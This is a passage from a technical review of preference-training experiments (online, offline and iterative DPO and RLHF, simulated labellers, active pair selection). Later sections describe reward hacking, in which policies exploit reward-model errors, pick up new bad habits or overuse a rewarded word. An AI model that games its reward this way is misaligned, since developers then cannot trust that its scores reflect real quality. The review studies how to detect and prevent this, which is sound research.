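| 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. On AlpacaEval with the GPT-4 judge, refreshing every 10 steps gave 95% of the gain from refreshing every step. Refreshing less often can lower costs because a developer can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel. On Arena-Hard, the results depended on the judge. With GPT-4, refreshing every 10 steps, every 5 steps and every step gave scores within about a point of each other. With GPT-4o, the scores were 38.2 for offline training, 43.0 for a refresh every 10 steps, 49.8 for every 5 and 50.4 for every step.

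Some of these gains may come from updating the reference model more often. In some configurations, Lanchantin and colleagues updated it whenever they updated the model generating the responses, so shorter intervals meant more frequent updates to both. On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made training more likely to collapse into very short responses.

The experiment also differs from the situation of a developer with a fixed set of labels, because the checker gave every new answer to a mathematics problem a new, correct label. The chat reward model's scores likewise added information from that model's own training data with each new response. The results show the value of judging current responses when new judgements are very easy to get.

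### Two tasks in sequence or together

Lanchantin and colleagues also compared training on mathematics and chat one after the other with training on a mix of the two, refreshing the responses at every step. GPT-4o judged the chat responses.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
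| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both mixed | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Order made a large difference here, unlike in Bhandari and colleagues' DPO experiments on fixed pairs. Training on chat last erased the gain in mathematics and left the model worse than at the start. Training on mathematics last preserved most of that gain, and the chat scores were higher than after chat training alone. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat scores were higher because the chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and coding questions.

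Mixing gave the best mathematics score of the three combined runs, but chat followed by mathematics was only 2.6 points behind and did better on both chat benchmarks. But the runs differ in size. The chat-only model trained on 1,000 prompts, while the model that finished with chat had 100,000 chat prompts available, which may explain the latter's high AlpacaEval score.

### Online and offline training from the same labels

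*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training that start from the same labels, to test whether fresh responses help when no extra judgements are available. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, relabelled four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training used these labels directly. For online training, the team fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels and used it to judge pairs of responses that the policy generated at every step. The policies had 770 million parameters, and both methods used the IPO loss.

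Online training gave better policies than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, since the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

They then tested possible explanations, starting with coverage. They saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on all of them. Training on the pairs in the order they were collected repeats the online run exactly, because the updates are the same. After they shuffled the pairs, offline training did little better than on the original dataset, except on general chat, where it came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm. This is a rare experiment in which only the order of the data changes, and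 it suggests that a pair is most useful while the policy still writes responses like those in the pair.

Higher-quality responses did not close the gap either. A fully trained online policy wrote both responses in every pair, and the large preference model labelled them. Training the starting model offline on these pairs improved it only slightly, even though the responses were far better than its own.

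They also tested how well each model ranks existing responses. The separate preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size, but among the offline policies, ranking accuracy was not associated with response quality. The online policies wrote the best responses but ranked the original pairs no better than chance. The gap between online and offline policies persisted with larger policies and with a loss that does not compare two responses.

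The remaining factor was on-policy sampling itself. Offline training also improved when its pairs came from a model close to the starting policy, a setup that resembles the first stage of an online run. This describes when training works better but doesn't explain why.

### Why rounds help without new information

A preference model fitted to the first batch of labels cannot add information about what judges want. Let $T$ be the judges' true preferences, $D$ the labels they gave, and $D'$ the new pairs that the preference model labels. The new pairs depend on the true preferences only through $D$, so

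$$I(T; D') \le I(T; D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the judges never compared a formal answer with a casual one, the model can label ten million such pairs and still only guess which the judges would prefer.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that under ideal conditions, RLHF produces the same policy as DPO, even though it trains a reward model first. This holds for any number of labels, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

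They prove a related result for a variant of SPIN, a method that treats human-written answers as winners and the policy's own responses as losers. With a linear loss, the policy's own responses contribute nothing to the average update, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. On average, this version of SPIN therefore makes the same updates as supervised fine-tuning on the human answers.

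Experiments did not match the ideal case. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia, a family of open research models, to summarise posts. They used DPO both online and offline, with the same settings and number of updates. In the online round, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original labels picked the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred summaries from the online-trained policy to those from the offline one.

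They also found that, after one epoch of offline DPO, an online round improved the model more than a second epoch on the original pairs. However, they always used the policy that wrote the responses as the reference, so the online round also introduced a new reference model, which may account for part of its advantage.

Another test replaced the original dataset, whose summaries came from many models, with pairs of the starting model's own summaries labeled by GPT-4o. One online round from the starting model then only matched offline DPO. Both methods trained on summaries by the same model, so the tie suggests that the source of the responses contributed to the earlier gap. An online round after offline DPO still helped.

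Swamy and colleagues argue that the remaining gain arises because judging a response is often easier than writing one. In a maze, for example, checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simple, but a policy has to pick the right turn at every cell. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data. Policy training then only has to search the policies that do well under simple rules, while offline DPO has to search all possible policies.

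In support of this, a separate reward model predicted unseen preferences better than a policy trained on the same labels. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also about as good at choosing the best summary from a set, as expected if judging summaries is relatively easy. This does not violate the information limit, because offline DPO did not extract all the information in the labels.

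### How much a separate preference model contributes

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) reach a similar explanation in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* and test it more directly. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and about 4,700 training prompts from the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences. The separate preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same labels. It estimated preference probabilities more accurately than DPO did, and was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

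Their iterative DPO used a different third of the prompts in each of three rounds, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows results for the larger policy. The last win-rate column averages the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Win rate against starting model | Average win rate | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 63.3% | 0.92 |
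| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 41.2% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 61.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 72.7% | 2.67 |
| DP3O (offline) | 82.7% | 68.0% | 1.55 |

Iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in the third round. After two rounds, it had used more computation than offline DPO and produced a slightly worse model, although it had used only two thirds of the prompts.

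To isolate the preference model's contribution, Zhang and colleagues also ran the rounds with judgements derived from a DPO policy. The average win rate after three rounds was 66.8%, compared with 72.7% using judgements from a separate preference model and 63.3% for offline DPO. On these figures, fresh responses account for a little over a third of the gain over offline DPO, and better judgements account for the rest. The split is approximate because it comes from one model and one dataset, and the two effects may interact.

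If the judge matters this much, offline training should be able to use one too. This is the idea behind DP3O, the method in the last row of the table. It fits a separate preference model to the labels, then trains the policy on the original pairs with a softened target:

$$\text{target} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the labelled winner is better. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 0.6$, the policy is trained toward 80% confidence in the label instead of 100%. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and every smaller value tested did better.

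Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but in this experiment it closed half the gap in average win rate between DPO and iterative DPO. It took 42% less training time than iterative DPO. On larger models, it improved modestly on DPO, raising the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 17.6 for Mistral 7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 for Llama 3 8B.

They suggest that the separate model learns better because it has less capacity to memorise. At the 1.4-billion-parameter size, the separate model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the policy's has about 103 million. When they trained both on random labels for three epochs, DPO fitted the labels almost perfectly, whereas the separate model's loss stayed near the level of guessing. This result may not hold for larger models or longer training, since Cohere's reward models did memorise their data.

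Relying on a learned judge also carries a risk. Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% or 45% of the labels at random and measured the average win rate again:

| Method | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels reversed, each round made the policy worse, because the preference model had learned little and iterative DPO treated its predictions as certain. Both noise levels are extreme, because the original labels already disagreed with the true ranking about 30% of the time. The reversals raised the share of wrong labels to roughly 42% at the lower level and 48% at the higher. At the lower level, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO by the third round.

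A better judge cannot fully explain the advantage of refreshed responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same judge for offline and online training, and the online model still scored 30 points higher on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy at ranking responses does not predict how well it writes. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the advantage in the Pythia experiments came from the accuracy of the model that labels the policy's training data.

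### When existing responses work better

Some models learn more from other models' responses than from their own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models for two rounds of DPO on the roughly 61,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. In each round they used either the dataset's existing responses, which various other models had written, or two new responses from the current policy. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair. Each round lasted one epoch and took the model it started from as its reference. The scores are for AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

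| Responses used | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Existing | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Existing, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Own, then existing | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

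The two rows that begin with a round on existing responses compare an extra epoch with an extra round more cleanly than the test by Swamy and colleagues, because the reference model resets in both. For Llama, a second pass over the existing pairs added 0.1 points, while new responses to the same prompts added 12.8. For Zephyr, the gains were 3.0 and 12.5. New responses can therefore improve results much more than a second pass over existing ones.

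None of these studies directly compares repeated prompts with new ones, but indirect evidence suggests that new prompts matter less than new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues got large gains while reusing a small set of chat prompts many times, and Swamy and colleagues found that nearly tripling the number of prompts in an online round barely improved the summaries.

In Zephyr's first round, by contrast, training the fine-tuned model on existing responses added 12.7 points, while training it on its own responses added only 5.6. Using existing responses first and its own second gave a score of 33.3, compared with 22.2 for the reverse order. Phi-2 and Qwen did best with existing responses in both rounds, as did Pythia 6.9B when it started with them. However, these three models all scored below 10, and many of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

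Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about what judges prefer and rarely writes good responses, so it benefits from varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it needs high-quality responses that help it choose among good answers. On this account, Llama was already in the second stage because its developer had aligned it before release, while Zephyr reached that stage after one round of training on existing responses.

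One test of the idea was to train Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama. These responses were better than the existing ones, but the two in each pair were more alike, as measured by the probabilities that a model gave them. Used in the first round, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's score to only 13.5, about the same as Zephyr's own responses did. Used after a round on existing responses, they raised it from 20.8 to 29.3, while Zephyr's own responses raised it to 33.3. Llama's pairs therefore produced more than half of the gain that Zephyr's own responses gave over a second round of existing responses. The rest may come from the match with Zephyr's current policy, the factor that tests by Tang and colleagues did not rule out.

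The stages also help explain why Tang and colleagues gained so little from training a weak starting model on a strong policy's responses. But the Llama pairs were both high in quality and low in variety, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

Sun and colleagues propose a simple check to help developers choose which responses to use in the next round of training. The current policy writes two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the preference model compares each with two existing responses. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the next round should use the policy's own responses. Otherwise, it should use the existing ones. The check takes about 3% as much compute as an epoch of training.

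With DPO, the check picked the better option in 14 of 15 cases across five models, counting those where the difference was small. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses. It won 58% of the comparisons but then gained more from existing responses (8.5 points) than from its own (5.5). The check also failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another way of training on preference pairs. After a round on existing responses, Llama won 66% of the comparisons, but a round on its own responses then cut its score from 28.9 to 12.7.

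## Experiments that collect new labels in rounds

With a fixed reward model, every later round depends on judgements made before it. Collecting new labels in each round removes this limit because annotators can judge the current policy's outputs. Testing this with people is expensive, so most experiments simulate the annotator with a larger reward model that labels the pairs. Two of these experiments cover most of the decisions a developer faces. Asghari and colleagues varied how often they updated the models, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, varied what each round keeps from the previous ones.

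### Four schedules for collecting labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 prompts for training, with one label for each, and another 2,000 for tuning and evaluation. Their simulated annotator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It picked each winner at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, so the labels were noisy, as human labels are.

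The team compared four schemes:

1. In offline RLHF, the starting model writes two responses to every prompt, the simulator labels each pair, and a reward model trains on all the labels. The policy then trains against that reward model. The team saves a checkpoint every 160 steps and keeps the one with the best win rate on the tuning prompts.
2. In periodic RLHF, the team follows the same procedure for 400 batches of 64 pairs, or 25,600 labels. The resulting policy writes the responses for the next 400 batches. After each round, the team trains a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting points, using all the labels so far.
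3. In online RLHF, both models change after every batch of 64. The latest policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two picked at random. The reward model makes one update on these labels. The policy then makes two, one on the labelled prompts and one on 64 further prompts that have only reward model scores.
4. Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, except that the simulator compares the two responses about which the reward model is least certain.

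Periodic RLHF retrains from scratch in each round. With 200,000 labels, it goes through almost eight rounds and takes about 4.6 times as many training steps as offline RLHF. Retraining after every batch of 64 would take more than 1,500 times as many. Online RLHF avoids these extra steps by adjusting the existing models.

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did best. Comparing the offline and periodic schemes gives the cleanest test of collecting labels in rounds, because the main difference between them is which policy wrote the responses. Both use the same update rule and random pairs, start from the same models, and train the reward model on each label once.

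### The affirmative nudge

Frequent updates caused a problem of their own. The win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Keeping an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but both gave a worse policy. The team solved it with a small constant, $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. For a prompt $X$ with responses $Y$ and $Y'$, the policy moves in the direction

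$$\big(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $Y$ beats $Y'$. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent parameters.

The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If $p = 0.7$ and there is no nudge, it raises the probability of $Y$ and lowers that of $Y'$, each with strength 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, the strengths become 0.25 and 0.15. The policy still learns which response is better, but it raises the probability of winners more strongly than it lowers that of losers.

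Asghari and colleagues do not explain why such a small term prevents the collapse. One possible reason lies in how the policy samples. During training it picks each token from the five it considers most likely. For tokens sampled this way, the nudge contributes on average

$$\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \log M$$

where $M$ is the total probability of those five tokens. The nudge therefore keeps probability on text that the policy already tends to write. Lowering a losing response has no such safeguard, and the probability it gives up can move to tokens that appear in none of the sampled responses. DPO can fail in a similar way when it lowers the probability of both responses in a pair.

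The team also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF.

### Measuring the reward model's uncertainty

Information-directed exploration chooses informative pairs to label by estimating where the reward model might be wrong. To make these estimates, the team added 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. One network in each pair has fixed random weights, and the other trains on the labels. Adding each pair's two outputs to the main score gives 100 slightly different reward models.

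The trained networks learn to cancel out the random networks for kinds of response with many labels, so the 100 predictions agree. The predictions differ where labels are few, because the random networks still affect them.

The method sends the judge the pair whose predicted win probability has the highest variance across the models. Suppose half the models give the first response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is right. If all the models predict 50%, the outcome is just as hard to predict, but the variance is zero because the predictions agree, so another label would teach the models little.

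### Where the tenfold gain comes from

Matching 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000 is a larger gain than earlier work on active exploration had reported, which was two to five times on a narrower range of prompts. But the schemes differ in more than their timing:

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the labelled responses | starting model | last round's policy | latest policy | latest policy |
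| Pair sent to the judge | random | random | random | most uncertain of 120 |
| Pairs the policy trains on, per label | 1 | 1 per round | 4 | 4 |
| How the team picks those pairs | at random | at random | mostly highest against lowest score | mostly highest against lowest score |
| Affirmative nudge | no | no | yes | yes |

In the last two schemes, three of the four pairs contrast high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, as in iterative DPO. These pairs give the policy a much stronger signal than random pairs. They require no extra labels, and a developer with a single batch could use them too. The published comparison has no offline run with contrasting pairs and the nudge, so part of the tenfold gain may come from better policy training rather than from the timing of the labels.

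The design favours the offline baseline in one way, because the label count excludes the roughly 20,000 simulator judgements needed to pick the best of about 20 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts.

The paper also projects that with a million labels the gain would reach 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation, and no one has run the experiment. The team fitted each scheme's win rate with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

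where $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each scheme. Under this formula, the gain grows as $n$ raised to the power $b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}} - 1$. Going from a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2 between the two exponents. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230, and if it were 2.6, about 5,200. The projection also needs the offline curve to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times more than the largest offline run. And the formula assumes that both schemes would eventually win every comparison.

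### Keeping or discarding old labels

Wolf and colleagues used much smaller models from the Pythia family, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulated feedback, supplied the labels and the "gold" score that stood in for true quality. In each of the four rounds, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the pairs, a new reward model trained on them for five epochs, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, which is unusually many.

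After one round, the gold score rose and then fell, dropping below zero once the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model passed about 200. The fall shows severe overoptimisation, though zero has no special meaning on this scale. For a response of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, a divergence of 200 means the policy makes each token it writes, on average, about 2.2 times as likely as the fine-tuned model would.

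The set-up did little to stop the policy from going that far. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced its reward by only 0.02 points. A developer who used a stronger penalty would see less overoptimisation, and probably a smaller benefit from rounds that correct it.

The first decision was whether to train each new reward model on the newest 1,000 labels, a sample of 1,000 spread equally over all rounds, or every label so far. Using every label gave the best gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest labels. Including some prompts more than once in a sample made little difference.

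All three options require collecting the same number of labels, so pooling adds only computation. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 labels and the others had 1,000, so much of the advantage probably comes from the amount of data. Pooling also avoids the risk of training one model on the same label too many times, because each round trains a new reward model that makes at most five passes over each label.

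Labeling fresh responses also helped. In the fourth round, the reward model trained only on the newest labels had exactly as many labels as the first round's reward model, and the policy restarted from the same point. Yet the policy's gold score stayed positive at divergences where the first round's policy had collapsed. The difference is that the newest labels covered responses from a policy that had already trained against a reward model, whereas the first round's labels covered only the fine-tuned model's responses.

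The study has no run in which all 4,000 labels are for the starting model's responses, so it cannot show how collecting labels in rounds compares with collecting the same number in a single batch. Asghari and colleagues make that comparison but do not vary which labels they keep.

Wolf and colleagues also tested whether combining the reward models from different rounds could replace pooling. They tried the average of the models' scores, the lowest of their scores, and a single model with averaged weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly beat the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the average and the lowest score improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round. But both methods require running every reward model during policy training.

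### Where to restart the policy

Each round can start from the original fine-tuned model, from the last round's policy, or from a mixture of weights:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

Here $\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}}$ is the policy at the start of the previous round, $\pi_{k-1}$ is the policy at the end of that round, and $\eta$ sets how much of the change between them to keep. With $\eta = 1$, training continues from $\pi_{k-1}$.

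Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover from early overoptimisation. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Matching runs that sampled labels in the same way but restarted from the fine-tuned model improved every round. Continuing also made the policy's outputs less varied, which left it with fewer alternatives to learn from. Mixing the weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds did not recover.

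These results seem to conflict with those of Dong and colleagues, who continued from the latest policy and reported no loss. The reference model may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, while Wolf and colleagues used the model that each round started from. A policy trained continuously could therefore drift further in every round without any penalty for its earlier drift. Wolf and colleagues changed the starting point and the reference together, so their experiment doesn't show that continuing is harmful when the reference stays fixed.

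Restarting means each policy has to relearn what the previous one had learned, and it limits how far the policy can improve within the steps of a single round. With pooled labels and restarts, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round, whichever options the team chose. At high divergence, the distribution of the reward model's scores also moved away from that of the gold scores, even in rounds where the averages were close.

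### Small batches of new labels

A developer can also combine occasional new labels with many judgements from a reward model that is kept up to date. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. The policy generates pairs of responses, the reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs. At regular intervals, the true judge labels a small batch of recent pairs, and both the policy and the reward model train on these labels. The policy trained on 16 to 32 pairs labelled by the reward model for each new label from the judge.

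Four of the tasks had a known true score, such as the number of different nouns in a 50-token answer. On these tasks, the team tested a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 labels for the starting model's responses. As the policy changed, its new responses generally became harder for this reward model to judge, and the reward model's accuracy fell at some points to about 50%, no better than guessing. The updated reward model's accuracy stayed well above that, although it was trained on between 2,600 and 5,600 labels in total.

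The extra judgements also made the labels more effective. In a task that rewarded the use of certain words, D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach a score that took 300 with DPO trained only on the judge's own labels. D2PO also reached higher scores in a second task and the maximum score sooner in a third. It had no clear advantage in arithmetic.

The reward model had to be separate from the policy. When the policy judged its own responses, training failed to converge on two tasks and did poorly on a third. A second model trained with DPO on the judge's labels alone worked about as well as an ordinary reward model. Three of the four tasks used a policy with only 125 million parameters, and none used one with more than 1.3 billion.

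### What a simulated annotator leaves out

In the studies by Asghari and Wolf and their colleagues, the same model labels the pairs and grades the final policy. If that model overrates long answers, a method that learns its preferences quickly also learns this mistake quickly, and the longer answers raise the win rate even if they are no better. The experiments can detect when a policy exploits the small reward model it trains against, but not when it exploits the labeling model.

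In *D2PO*, Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on chat prompts, treating either GPT-4 or a strong public reward model as the true judge. The D2PO method scored higher than its rivals with these judges, but it had no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge and different prompts.

Simulated labels are also more consistent than human ones. The simulator of Asghari and colleagues follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so its only inconsistency is random noise, which averages out with more labels. People have lasting disagreements, so some of the pairs that seem most informative based on the 100 networks may be ones people would not agree on, however many labels were collected.

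A simulator produces labels immediately, so updating after every 64 labels causes no delay. With human annotators, a team would need them available at every update, or would have to let the policy keep training while it waited for labels. Rounds of 25,600 labels fit weekly deliveries better, and their advantage over a single batch is the result most likely to carry over to human labeling.

Simulation lets researchers compare schedules fairly. Fatigue and shifting standards don't affect the judge's labels between rounds, and researchers can repeat a run with eight seeds and measure true quality hundreds of times during training. Because the same judge labels the data for every schedule, its biases should distort the ranking of the schedules less than the size of the gains. The tenfold figure is therefore less certain than the finding that fresh labels work better than a single batch.

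### Updating the reward model without new labels

Several methods try to keep the reward model accurate on the current policy without asking the judge for new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to write. Its reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's new responses, and the final reward is higher than with standard training. But reweighting can only use responses already in the data, so there are few or no pairs to emphasise if the policy has moved to answers the starting model almost never wrote. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, so its scores can adapt as the policy changes.

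*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) creates new training pairs for the reward model from the policy's answers before and after a round of DPO. After the policy is trained with the current reward model, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the method treats the new policy's answer as the winner. It discards pairs in which the reward model scores the old answer much higher. The reward model is retrained on the remaining pairs, mixed with some labelled by the original reward model, and then scores answers for the next round of DPO.

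With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the results were:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Average AlpacaEval answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.1 | 20.6 | 1,899 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 1,989 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 43.4 | 33.3 | 1,961 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 47.2 | 34.7 | 1,930 |
| Mutual-Taught, round 1 | 38.4 | 33.9 | 1,943 |
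| Mutual-Taught, round 2 | 54.1 | 38.4 | 2,177 |

Without the pairs that compare old and new answers, the scores fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, which would leave the method about level with iterative DPO. The updated reward model also helped Mistral 7B, which scored 46.8 on AlpacaEval 2 when that reward model judged its responses, compared with 42.0 using the original. When Shi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, they restarted both models from their original versions and used the trained ones only to generate better data. This is close to the restart that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

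The method's weak point is its assumption that later answers are better. The policy has just been trained to score well on the reward model, so if it learned to exploit an error in that model, the method labels the exploiting answer as the better one. The filter offers little protection because it relies on the same reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a reward model and a policy that adapt to each other without outside checks can both settle on the same shortcuts.

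True labels from a judge reduce this risk but may not remove it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's responses determine what the reward model learns next, and that ordinary training ignores this. They derive a correction to the reward. In its simplest form it is

$$-\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r \rVert^2$$

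where $r$ is the reward model's score for a response, $U$ is its true value, and the last factor measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. Overrated responses lose reward, and they lose more if training on them would change their score a lot.

In their small simulations, the uncorrected loop drifted away from the best response mainly when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. A larger reward model prevented much of this drift. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on labels from a simulated judge. On TruthfulQA questions, a corrected version that needed the judge's true preferences won 63% of non-tied comparisons, and one that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 55%. Neither test included a fixed reward model, so they do not show that retraining the reward model made the policy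 worse.

Even true labels cannot correct a flaw that every response shares. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to write stories until almost all of them contained the word "galactic". If 95% of a policy's stories contain the word, only about one pair in ten includes a story with it and a story without it. Pairing new stories with those of an earlier policy would give that contrast in nearly every pair, but a judge would still need to pick the winner.

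Baldo and colleagues deliberately built such contrasts in a second task, counselling. They listed the bad habits that a 35-billion-parameter policy had picked up from a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They then added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each comparing a good reply without these habits to a reply with at least one of them. The retrained reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely rose, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against this model, its quality on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell, and most of its bad habits were new.

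This was a single retraining, with pairs chosen by the old reward model's scores and a list of known flaws. It suggests that a reward model needs repeated correction while the policy is still learning. Baldo and colleagues corrected the reward repeatedly without retraining the reward model. Every five steps, they used a language model to check the policy's replies for new bad habits, and the policy then lost half a point of reward for each one it showed. Late in training, its replies averaged 3.84 on the counselling benchmark, compared with 3.39 for a policy trained on the original reward model alone.

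## Experiments on choosing which pairs to label

A developer who buys labels in rounds can use what the model has learned so far to choose which pairs to label next. Asghari and colleagues used this active selection as part of a method that reduced the number of labels needed tenfold. The usual baseline is to choose pairs at random, which takes almost no effort. Published results range from a tenfold saving in labels over random choice to no benefit.

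### The selection rules

Some rules choose prompts by policy entropy, which estimates how varied the policy's responses to a prompt are:

$$\mathcal{H}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are responses sampled from the policy. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the model can already predict which poems people like, so entropy is only loosely related to how much the model would learn from a label.

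A margin rule chooses pairs by the difference between the predicted scores of the two responses, $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$. In DPO, these scores come from the policy itself. The model can't predict the winner in the pairs with the smallest margins. It is most confident about the pairs with the largest margins, so labeling those helps mainly when the model is wrong. Researchers have tried choosing the pairs with the smallest margins and choosing those with the largest.

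Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use a confidence width, which measures how little the earlier labels reveal about a pair. Let $z$ be the difference between the two responses' features, the numbers from which a linear reward model computes its scores. Then

$$\text{width}(z)=\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}, \qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s \sigma'(m_s)\,z_s z_s^\top$$

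The sum runs over the pairs labelled so far, $m_s$ is a pair's predicted margin, $\sigma'(m)=\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The width is large if few labelled pairs differ in the way this pair does.

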